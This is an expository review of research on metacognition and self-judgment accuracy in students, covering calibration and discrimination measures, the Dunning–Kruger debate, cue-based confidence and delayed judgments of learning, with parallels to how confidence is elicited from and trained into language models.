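# What research on teaching students to recognize their own ignorance offers the training of AI models

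## What does it mean to recognize one's own ignorance, and how is it measured?

Metacognition is the knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking. A student who rereads a paragraph because it made no sense, or skips a chapter because she thinks she knows it, acts on a judgment about her own mind. Such judgments are often wrong. Psychologists have measured their accuracy since the 1960s, and educators have tried many ways to improve it. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face a related problem, because these programs produce false answers as fluently as true ones. One response is to train a model to give, with each answer, a probability that it is right.

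John Flavell, the developmental psychologist who established the term in the 1970s, divided metacognition into knowledge and experiences (Eberhart, Schäfer and Bryce, 2025, *Are metacognition interventions in young children effective?*). A child has metacognitive knowledge if she knows that she usually struggles with reading, and she has a metacognitive experience when she notices halfway down a page that she has not understood it. Recognizing one's own ignorance on a particular question consists largely of such experiences.

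Later researchers extended the term "metacognition" to cover planning, choosing strategies and reflecting on results. When Eberhart and colleagues pooled 67 studies of programs that taught metacognition to young children, they found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations immediately afterwards. The outcomes ranged from school achievement to self-efficacy, so that figure does not establish that the children became better at judging what they knew. Researchers use the term even more loosely for language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, and many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. The narrower ability to judge one's own knowledge has the advantage that researchers can check each judgment against a result.

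### Monitoring and control

Most research on recognizing one's own ignorance starts from a model that the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) presented in *Metamemory*. The model splits mental activity into two levels. Memorizing, recalling and problem-solving happen at the object-level, while the meta-level contains a working picture of that activity. Information passes between the levels in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compared to using a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, in that information from the object-level updates the picture. Control is like speaking, in that the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object-level is doing.

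A student preparing for an exam might decide how well she needs to know each item, study one, judge how well she knows it, and move on once she thinks she has reached her target. If she overestimates how well she knows it, she will stop too early, even if her rule for stopping is sensible. Nelson and Leonesio told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but the students later recalled 49% of the items. Some may have tired of the task, and Nelson and Narens called for more work on motivation, but students who overestimated how well they knew the items would fall short in the same way.

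Nelson and Narens treated a person reporting on their own mind as an imperfect measuring instrument and studied its distortions. In their first experiments, begun in 1976, people judged very consistently which items they would later recognize, but their judgments were almost useless as predictions. For a while the two researchers compared this to a fun-house mirror, which shows the same false image every time. They eventually concluded that the participants had learned the material too poorly to have much to monitor.

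The timing of a judgment also matters. Before studying, a learner can predict how hard the material will be (an ease-of-learning judgment). During or after study, she can predict how she will do on a later test (a judgment of learning). When she cannot recall an answer, she may still sense that she would recognize it (a feeling of knowing). After answering, she can estimate how likely her answer is to be right (a retrospective confidence judgment). Nelson and Narens reported that the three predictive judgments correlate only weakly with one another. A method that makes one of them more accurate may therefore leave the others unchanged, and a result about exam predictions may not apply to confidence in answers already given.

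### Two students with the same score

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. Beside each answer, they write how likely they think it is to be correct. Anna writes 70% every time. Ben writes 90% beside his seven right answers and 60% beside his three wrong ones.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. Anna is perfectly calibrated because exactly 70% of the answers she marked 70% were right. Ben is overconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and a score of 70%. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ben's discrimination is perfect, but Anna has none, so her ratings can't be used to tell which three answers to check.

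| Measure | How to compute it | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average confidence minus proportion correct | 0 | +0.11 |
| Absolute deviation, whole test | The same difference, ignoring its sign | 0 | 0.11 |
| Absolute deviation, item by item | Average distance between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of similar confidence | 0 | 0.25 |
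| Gamma | Agreement in rank order between confidence and correctness | undefined | +1 |
| AUC | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | Average squared distance between confidence and outcome | 0.21 | 0.115 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias score. Ben was 10 points too low on his right answers and 60 points too high on his wrong ones, yet his bias is only 11 points. Expected calibration error, common in computer science, avoids this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. For Ben that gives 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.25.

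The education literature often groups measures of this sort under "absolute accuracy", but measures that share this label can rank the same students differently. When a researcher compares each student's average confidence with their total score, Anna's deviation is zero and she does better than Ben. When the researcher compares confidence with the outcome of each item and averages the distances, Ben does better, with an average distance of 0.25 to Anna's 0.42, because the item-by-item measure also rewards discrimination.

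Gamma and AUC (area under the curve) measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. Ben's answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and in every pair the right answer has the higher confidence. Gamma is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total of the two. It leaves out ties, so it is undefined for Anna, whose pairs are all ties. AUC counts each tie as half a correctly ordered pair, so Anna scores 0.5, which is chance level.

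Nelson and Narens preferred gamma because it needs no assumptions about how confidence is distributed, and they held that a person's general readiness to be confident does not change its expected value. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, dispute the second claim. They cite simulations in which gamma shifted with the overall tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, so a difference in that tendency between two groups could be mistaken for a difference in insight. Fleming and Lau recommend measures such as AUC, which the tendency should not affect.

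AUC also has a weakness, because it depends on how well people do the task. Someone guessing on a two-choice test cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. A student who learns more chemistry may therefore discriminate better on a chemistry test without having become any better at judging herself. Fleming and Lau favor metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's discrimination with the best that their performance on the task would allow. Liu and colleagues describe one comparison of language models in which AUC and an efficiency measure produced opposite rankings.

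The Brier score, devised for weather forecasts, combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the proportion right times the proportion wrong, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both students. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level departs from the overall average, so it rises with discrimination. Anna's calibration error and resolution are both zero, so her score is 0.21. Ben has a calibration error of 0.115 and a resolution of 0.21, so his score is 0.21 + 0.115 − 0.21 = 0.115. Lower scores are better, so Ben does much better than Anna despite her perfect calibration.

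The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If Anna believes each answer has a 70% chance of being right, she expects a score of 0.21 by writing 70%, and 0.25 by writing either 50% or 90%. Average absolute deviation lacks this property, because Anna could cut her expected score from 0.42 to 0.30 by writing 100% every time. Exam designers have used proper scoring rules in marking schemes, and developers now use Brier-style and logarithmic scores as training rewards for language models, as *When Words Fall Short* (2026) notes in its review of the field.

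"Improved self-judgment" can therefore describe two different changes. A student who used to write 95% beside every answer and learns to write 70% has removed 25 points of overconfidence, but she still does not know which topics to restudy. A student who becomes less confident on the answers she gets wrong can use that to decide what to restudy, even if her numbers remain too high. Ben's fault is also easier for someone else to correct than Anna's. A teacher who knew Ben's habits could read his 90% as "right" and his 60% as "wrong" without losing any information, but could not use Anna's numbers to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Nelson and Narens mention a 1986 experiment in which people showed Ben's pattern, with confidence that ranked their answers very well but was still too high overall.

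Many classroom studies collect only one judgment per test, such as a predicted exam score. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall rating cannot separate the two abilities. For example, Anna and Ben could both have predicted seven out of ten.

### Getting a confidence from a language model

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, in any stretch of text. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal values so that it predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains this process for non-specialists. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, which are scored, and the training makes high-scoring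 behavior more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists human preferences and automatic checks as possible sources of the score. Supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people teaches a model little about its own errors, because the doubt or certainty it copies reflects what the writers knew, unless developers build the examples from the model's own record of successes and failures. Reinforcement learning can score the model's stated confidence directly against the answer that came with it.

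There are three main ways to get a confidence estimate from a trained model. The simplest is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" (verbalized confidence). Researchers still know little about how a model produces this estimate, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). It might reflect how probable the words of the answer were, or some separate evaluation.

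Because models usually pick their words with some randomness, a researcher can also ask the model the same question many times and see how strongly the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point to a parallel in psychologist Asher Koriat's proposal that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

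The remaining method is to read the model's internal states. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probability the model assigned to each option. For other questions, the researcher can have the model answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". The researcher can also train a probe, a small statistical classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer will be correct. Steyvers and Peters conclude that confidence taken from token probabilities generally separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than confidence the model writes out.

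A model's confidence can refer to a single answer or to how often the model answers the question correctly over repeated attempts. If it is correct in six attempts out of ten, 60% is the right confidence for the question, but each answer is either right or wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate these two targets and show that a judge who knew for certain whether one sampled answer was correct would still predict poorly how the model does over many attempts. Similarly, a student's judgment of learning predicts her future performance, while her retrospective confidence concerns an answer she has already given.

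Models show a contrast much like the one between Anna and Ben. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the three methods on five small Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions and mathematics problems. The models were right 28% of the time on the 842 questions with all three signals. Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The internal probe's Brier score was 0.152. Assigning 28% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.202.

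Stated confidence was well calibrated because it stayed near the average success rate, much as Anna's did, after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals for each model and question set. Before recalibration, when the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher. Without recalibration, stated confidence can do worse than a probe on calibration as well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a model trained to forecast events. A probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time.

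The wording of the request matters too, at least in models as small as these. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. The three measures barely correlated. A test-taker who is truly 90% sure should answer under those rules, since answering gains 0.7 points on average. But the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had rated their confidence at 90 or above.

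## Why do students misjudge what they know?

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, proposed that people infer the state of their memory from cues, meaning any information that usually goes along with remembering. On this cue-utilization view, a judgment is accurate only to the extent that its cues predict performance on the later test. Koriat argued against the direct-access hypothesis, which holds that students judge what they know by directly sensing how strong each memory is.

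Koriat sorted the cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how closely two words are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as how often the student has reviewed an item and by what technique. Mnemonic cues come from the student's experience of handling the material, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Students can reason explicitly from the first two classes ("I have read this twice, so I should know it"), but mnemonic cues mostly work as a feeling. Mnemonic cues are useful because they tend to reflect both how hard the material is and how much the student has studied it.

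In Koriat's first experiment, 32 Hebrew-speaking undergraduates studied 50 word pairs for five seconds each. The pairs ranged from easy (cow–milk) to hard (citizen–fox). After each pair, the students estimated their chances of recalling the second word when shown the first. They took a recall test after the full list. Half then repeated the procedure with the same list and half with a new one.

The students accounted well for difficulty when predicting their recall. They recalled more of the easy pairs than the hard ones, by 29 percentage points, and predicted a gap of 35. They accounted much less for repetition, which raised recall by 30 points but predictions by only 16. If they had been reading the strength of their memories directly, their predictions should have risen about as much as their recall. Their underestimate of recall grew from about 5 points on the first round to about 18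 on the second.

Their discrimination also improved between the two rounds, with gamma rising from 0.58 to 0.67. Koriat attributes this to students relying less on how hard a pair looked and more on how it felt to retrieve it. Consistent with this, their predictions followed rated difficulty less closely the second time. But students who got a new list improved almost as much (from 0.59 to 0.65) without any such change, so practice at the task may account for much of the gain.

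Koriat also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which the two kinds of cue conflicted. Participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better.

Relying on ease is often sensible, because people remember better what they learn easily, as *Easy Comes* (Koriat, 2008) showed. Effort is harder to interpret. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) shows that confidence falls with effort when the item demands the work, but rises with effort when the learner chooses to put more in. A student who spent ten minutes on a theorem has to know why it took that long before she can conclude anything about how well she knows it.

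People can give a lot of weight to a nearly worthless cue, such as print size. When experimenters show people words in large or small type and ask for a judgment of learning, a prediction of how well they will remember each word, people expect to remember the large ones better. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions* (Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque, 2018) combined 28 such experiments and confirmed that type size affected both these predictions and the choice of which words to restudy. Participants did remember large words very slightly better, although no single experiment had found a significant difference. Their mistake was to overestimate this advantage. Judging after a delay reduced the effect of type size on predictions but did not remove it.

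The illusion may matter little in ordinary study. In *Finding the limits of the metacognitive illusion*, 100 people took a quiz on Swahili words and saw the right answer in type that was larger than, smaller than or the same size as that of the wrong answers. Type size had no significant effect on their judgments or memory.

### Mistaking familiarity for understanding

A student can check whether she remembers a word pair by trying to recall it, but it is harder to check whether she understands how something works. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. They re-rated their initial understanding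 after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and again after reading an expert's explanation.

The ratings dropped once people had tried to explain, and they stayed below the original level. Rozenblit and Keil named this error the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strong for devices and natural phenomena such as tides, but much weaker for film plots, facts such as the capitals of countries, and procedures such as baking cookies. If any demanding writing task simply made people more modest, describing how to bake cookies should have lowered their ratings by a similar amount.

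Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons for the difference. People often tell stories and recite facts, so they have had chances to learn where their knowledge stops, but they are seldom asked to explain how a lock works. It is also easy to test whether someone knows a fact, such as the name of a capital, but hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Finally, someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal from its visible parts, and can easily mistake what she sees for what she remembers. In Koriat's terms, recognizing a device's parts and knowing what it does are cues that poorly predict whether a person can explain it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on Keil's experiments to argue that scientists may overrate their own explanations in the same way.

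### Do the weakest students overrate themselves most?

In some subjects, a student needs the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that weak performers therefore carry a "dual burden" of making mistakes and being unable to see them. They gave Cornell undergraduates four tests and, on three of them, asked the students to estimate how many questions they had answered correctly.

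| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: score | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: score | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning, 20 questions | 45 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card-selection logic, 10 problems | 140 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 10 | just under 9 |

The remaining test asked students to rate jokes, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Across all four tests, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

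Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the strongest and weakest students to mark five classmates' papers. The weakest students' marking correlated 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the strongest. After discovering that others found the test harder than they did, the strongest students raised their estimates of their own rank. The weakest did not lower theirs, even though they had seen better papers than their own.

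The card-selection study went further by changing what the students knew. After they had taken the test and estimated their scores, half of them spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught the logic needed for such problems, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. Among students from the bottom quarter, the trained group marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for the untrained group. The trained students also lowered their estimated scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

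Critics point out that the pattern in the table can arise without any difference in insight. On the logical reasoning test, the best and worst students both guessed that they had about 14 right. If everyone in a class guessed 14 regardless of performance, the weak students would overestimate their scores and the strong ones would underestimate theirs. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in 2002, according to *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022). Whenever estimates and scores correlate imperfectly, people with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates, an effect called regression to the mean. Most people also rate themselves as better than average. This optimism raises every estimate, which widens the gap between estimate and score for weak students and narrows it for strong ones.

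Kruger and Dunning answered the regression objection with their training study. The students' test scores were already fixed when they opened the training packet, so regression cannot explain why the trained group lowered its estimates while the untrained group did not. This is good evidence that learning a subject helps people judge their own work in it. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original overestimates, because the packet had just shown these students how to solve the problems they were marking.

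Magnus and Peresetsky offer a further statistical explanation. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their exam grade halfway through the exam, with a bonus point for coming within three points. Grades run from 0 to 100, so very weak students have little room to guess too low, and very strong students have little room to guess too high. They conclude that these limits, combined with random error, account for the whole effect. But to match the curve in their data closely, they needed random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the actual gaps between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of 13. The limits of the scale therefore probably explain less of the effect than Magnus and Peresetsky claim.

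Bad luck on test day also doesn't fully explain why low scorers seem to overrate themselves. A student who does worse than usual can land in the bottom group and seem to overrate herself. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) reduced the role of luck by measuring ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and still found the same pattern.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) also controlled for luck. Its 151 participants, most of them students in Edinburgh, first worked through 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill. They then worked through 90 more, rating their confidence after each answer, and estimated their overall score. The less skilled participants again overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and error in the estimated score.

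The confidence ratings, however, fit the dual-burden account badly. Weaker participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but their metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for puzzle performance, was no lower than anyone else's. They were also less confident on average than the stronger participants. When McIntosh and colleagues modeled the possible causes together, low scores alone produced the pattern, and differences in self-judgment slightly reduced it.

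Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) reached a different conclusion with much larger samples in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They treated a test-taker as a statistician who starts with a belief about her ability and updates it based on whether she thinks each answer was right. Each of these judgments is wrong with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.4 for everyone and a student gets 6 of 20 questions right. On average, she will recognize 60% of her 6 right answers and mistake 40% of her 14 wrong ones for right, and so count 3.6 + 5.6 = 9.2 correct answers. A student with 18 right will count 10.8 + 0.8 = 11.6. So even when both students judge their answers equally well, the weak one overestimates her score and the strong one underestimates hers. An optimistic starting belief raises both estimates.

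Jansen and colleagues compared this version with one in which ε falls as the score rises, which is Kruger and Dunning's hypothesis in mathematical form. They repeated the grammar test with 3,515 people and the logical reasoning test with 3,543. The second version fit better both times. On the logic test, its best estimate of ε fell from 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. The statistical evidence for the difference is strong, but letting ε vary reduced the squared error by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Most of the overestimation in these data can therefore be explained without assuming that low scorers are especially bad at judging their own answers.

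Two studies found that people who know less are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the studies disagree about whether this contributes to people overestimating how well they did. There is less support for the popular belief that ignorant people are unusually sure of themselves. *Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026) analyzed 11,229 results from a science literacy test and found that people who guessed at random could account for nearly all the gross overestimates. But *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), which gave 383 undergraduates an English test, reports that low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. The subject may explain the difference, since a student can usually tell when she hasn't solved a puzzle, but a sentence with a mistake in it can sound fine to her.

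### Why a firm error feels like knowledge

The weakest students on the card-selection test averaged 0.3 right answers out of ten but believed they had more than five. If they had been guessing, they would probably have felt some doubt, but a student who applies the same mistaken rule to every problem has no such warning.

Koriat (2012) gave a general account of this in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*. Faced with a choice between two answers, a person calls up a small sample of considerations, such as associations, half-remembered facts and hunches. She picks the answer that most of them favor, and her confidence depends on how lopsided the sample was. A simple index of this is

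self-consistency = 1 − √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of considerations in favor of the chosen answer. If all seven considerations agree, the index is 1. A split of six to one gives 0.65, and four to three gives 0.51, barely above the minimum of 0.5.

The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is true. Confidence is still a useful guide on most questions, because most of what people have learned about a topic supports the right answer. It fails when common knowledge is misleading. Someone asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may think of the opera house, the harbor and the Olympic Games, all of which make Sydney seem the more likely answer. Koriat found that on questions most people got wrong, those who gave the popular wrong answer were more confident than those who gave the right one.

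Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, found the same separation in visual perception. One experiment biased observers' reports by showing them a stimulus long enough to cause an aftereffect, and another did so by making some stimuli more common than others. The observers' confidence shifted along with their reports. They could tell which decisions they would be likely to repeat, but not that all their decisions had shifted. It is uncertain how far this account extends to schoolwork, because a two-way choice about a simple image is very different from an essay on the causes of a war. Agreement among a language model's sampled answers is limited in the same way, since it can show which answer the model is likely to repeat but not whether all its answers are biased.

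### Better cues or a better reading of them

If students judge what they know from cues, a teacher can change the cues or change how students interpret them. A student who tries to recall a chapter with the book closed, explains it to someone, or waits a day before judging has evidence that better reflects what she will have to do in the exam than a student who has just reread it. A teacher can also leave the cues as they are and teach students how much to trust them, for instance by repeatedly showing them how far off their predictions were.

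Misjudgments like these can be hard to correct. In the 2026 experiments reported in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, feedback did not eliminate the font-size illusion, the belief that words in larger type are easier to remember. The illusion did shrink over repeated rounds of study and testing when the words also differed in a feature that predicted memory. This suggests that people give up a bad cue more readily when they have a good one to use instead.

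These two remedies may not be enough when a student firmly believes a wrong answer. When she tries to recall the answer, the wrong one will come to mind quickly and easily, and every reason she can think of will support it. She needs an external standard to check her answer against, such as a worked solution. The weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's last study had no such standard until the packet taught them how to solve the problems.

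## Does recalling or explaining the material first make self-judgments more accurate?

Students judge their memory far more accurately if they first wait a little and then try to recall the answer. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) reported this in *When People's Judgments of Learning (JOLs) Are Extremely Accurate at Predicting Subsequent Recall*. Students studied unrelated pairs of nouns, such as ocean–tree. They judged half the pairs as soon as each one left the screen, and the other half only after moving on to other pairs. Each time, they saw the first word alone and rated how confident they were of recalling the second about ten minutes later. On the final test, they saw each first word again and tried to recall the second.

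Gamma averaged 0.38 for immediate judgments and 0.90 for delayed ones. This means that, excluding ties, students gave a higher rating to a pair they later recalled than to one they later forgot in 69% of comparisons when they judged immediately, and in 95% when they waited.

Later experiments usually found a smaller but still large difference. Rhodes and Tauber (2011), in *The Influence of Delaying Judgments of Learning on Metacognitive Accuracy*, combined 112 effect sizes from 4,554 participants and found that delay raised accuracy by 0.93 standard deviations. Hughes, Taylor and Thomas (2018), in *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy*, give an average gamma of 0.77 for delayed judgments and 0.42 for immediate ones. Most of this research measured discrimination, but Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008) note in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*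 that delayed judgments are also better calibrated.

The delay can be short, and was at least 30 seconds in an experiment in Dunlosky and Nelson's (1994) *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning … Depend on When the JOLs Occur?* They told 36 students to learn some word pairs by picturing the two things together and others by repeating the words aloud. The students later recalled 59% of the pictured pairs and 25% of the repeated ones. Their delayed judgments were higher for the pictured pairs, whereas students in earlier research who judged immediately had missed the difference. A student who judges too soon may therefore keep using a poor study method because it seems to work as well as a good one.

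### Why the answer has to be out of sight

Waiting helps much less if the student can see the answer when she judges. Dunlosky and Nelson varied both the delay and the prompt in a 1992 experiment, which Spellman and colleagues summarize. Some prompts showed only the first word of a pair (ocean–?) and others showed both words. Judgments were far more accurate when students waited and saw only the first word than under any other combination. In a later experiment at Columbia University, delayed judgments had a gamma of 0.72 when students saw only the first word and 0.43 when they saw both.

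A student who sees "ocean" and "tree" together on the screen can notice that the pair looks familiar or that the words go well together, but neither is good evidence that she will recall "tree" when shown only "ocean". A student who checks whether she understands a proof by rereading it has the same problem.

### What happens during the delay

Nelson and Dunlosky explained their result by the difference between short-term and long-term memory. Just after studying a pair, a student still has the second word in short-term memory. Almost every word comes to mind easily then, so ease of recall hardly separates strong memories from weak ones. Half a minute later, she has to retrieve the word from long-term memory, as she will on the test.

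*A Review of Judgments of Learning and Executive Functions in Spaced Learning* describes experiments by Bui and colleagues that support this explanation. Participants did another task, such as math problems, between studying an item and judging how well they had learned it. Immediate judgments became about as accurate as delayed ones, but only when the task was demanding enough. The benefit therefore seems to come from clearing short-term memory, which time alone usually does too.

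Clearing short-term memory would achieve little if students did not then try to recall the answer. Most of Nelson and Dunlosky's participants reported silently trying to recall the missing word, and their ratings fit this account. Immediate ratings cluster in the middle of the scale, while delayed ratings fall mostly at the two ends, as they would if people were rating successes and failures. Spellman and colleagues add that people required to recall the word explicitly before rating it use the scale the same way as people given no such instruction.

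However, students do not always make a full attempt to recall the word before judging. In *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention*, Tekin and Roediger (2021) compared making delayed judgments with having to type the missing word. In two of their three experiments, students who only judged the words remembered fewer of them two days later. Students also responded faster when they only had to judge than when they also had to recall the word. Tekin and Roediger conclude that people often stop searching their memory early, presumably because an early sense of whether they will recall the word is enough for a rating.

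### A prediction that partly fulfils itself

Recalling a word also makes it easier to recall again. Spellman and Bjork argued in *When Predictions Create Reality* (1992) that this could make delayed judgments look more accurate than they are. A student who silently recalls a word gives it a high rating and also improves her chances of remembering it on the test. If she can't recall it, she gives it a low rating and her chances don't improve. Her ratings then predict her test recall partly because rating the words changed it.

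Spellman and colleagues later built a simulation of this process. Suppose a student has a 52% chance of recalling pair A and a 38% chance of recalling pair B. When she judges them, she happens to recall B but not A. In the simulation, a successful recall halves the gap between a pair's chance of recall and 100%, so B rises to 38 + (100 − 38)/2 = 69%, while A stays at 52%. She rates B at 72 and A at 23, although she had originally learned A better. On the final test, however, she will recall B but not A 33% of the time (0.69 × 0.48), and A but not B only 16% of the time (0.31 × 0.52). Her mistaken judgment is now twice as likely to look right as to look wrong. Without the boost to B, the two figures would have been 18% and 32%.

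Even a student who knew the exact strength of every memory would not get a perfect gamma. Spellman and colleagues imagine 60 words in six equal groups, with a 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% chance of recall. A student who rated every word correctly would still sometimes forget an 80% word and remember a 20% one, so her gamma would be about 0.85. Nelson and Dunlosky's students scored 0.90, so a very high gamma need not mean very good insight. Their higher score does not prove that judging changed their memories, because a perfect judge would also score above 0.85 if most words were either firmly learned or not learned at all.

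Researchers at Columbia tested the self-fulfilling account by removing the advantage that recalled words had over the others. Forty undergraduates judged word pairs either immediately or after a delay, always from the first word alone. After each judgment, either the whole pair or just the first word reappeared for two seconds. When only the first word reappeared, gamma was 0.76 for delayed judgments and 0.36 for immediate ones. When the whole pair reappeared, the values were 0.53 and 0.43, too close to distinguish statistically. Seeing the pair again mainly helped students remember words they had rated low.

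The researchers' conclusion that delay affects memory and not self-judgment goes too far. A student who says she doesn't know a word and then sees the answer has not misjudged her memory, because she learned the word after judging it. Showing the pair would lower gamma even if every delayed judgment had been right when the student made it.

The boost to memory also seems small. According to Tekin and Roediger, Rhodes and Tauber found that students recalled only 0.03 standard deviations more after delayed judgments with the answer hidden than after immediate judgments. This comparison may understate the boost, since immediate judgments can improve memory too. Most likely, students gain better evidence by waiting and trying to recall, but the measured gain in accuracy somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Either way, a student who wants to know what to restudy benefits, because she finds out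 which words she cannot produce.

### Judging whether one has understood a text

Students find it harder to judge how well they have learned a text than a word pair, because they can remember much of a text without understanding it. In the usual experiment, students read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. The correlation between their predictions and their scores averages only about 0.24. *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2005) found that students' predictions became more accurate when they wrote down their own keywords after a delay. It found no benefit from delaying the prediction alone, from thinking about the text after a delay, or from reading keywords that someone else had chosen.

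The usual explanation draws on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory of reading. A reader remembers some of the exact words and individual statements, and she also builds a "situation model", an understanding of what the text describes and how it fits with what she already knows. Her memory of the words and statements fades quickly, but the situation model lasts longer, and she needs it to answer questions that require inference. If she writes a summary right after reading, she can fill it with details that are still fresh, and may take this as a sign that she has understood the text, but if she reads several other texts first, she has to reconstruct the main ideas.

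In *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, Anderson and Thiede (2008) found that students who summarized a text immediately often based their predictions on how well they could reproduce details, while those who summarized it after a delay more often considered how well they could describe the gist. Completing a diagram of the text after a delay can also make students' judgments more accurate.

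Other methods work during reading and need no delay. A student can explain to herself what each passage means and how it connects to the rest, or draw a concept map, a diagram that links the ideas in the text. Both tasks require her to build the situation model, so she notices when she cannot find a connection. In *Concept Mapping Improves Metacomprehension Accuracy Among 7th Graders* (2012), Redford and colleagues compared pupils who drew their own maps with pupils who received finished ones. Only those who drew the maps judged their understanding more accurately than a group without maps. A finished map, like the prompt that contains both words of a pair, lets the pupil follow the connections without supplying them.

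Across 28 effect sizes from 2,236 participants, methods of this kind improved discrimination by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, about half the effect of delay on word pairs. The methods were delayed summaries, keywords and diagrams, self-explanation, concept maps, rereading, and telling students what kind of test to expect. Each had a significant positive effect except self-explanation, which helped in several experiments but not in another. The delayed tasks are less dependable with children. Keywords helped primary-school pupils in some experiments but not in others, perhaps because young children often pick words that miss the point of the text.

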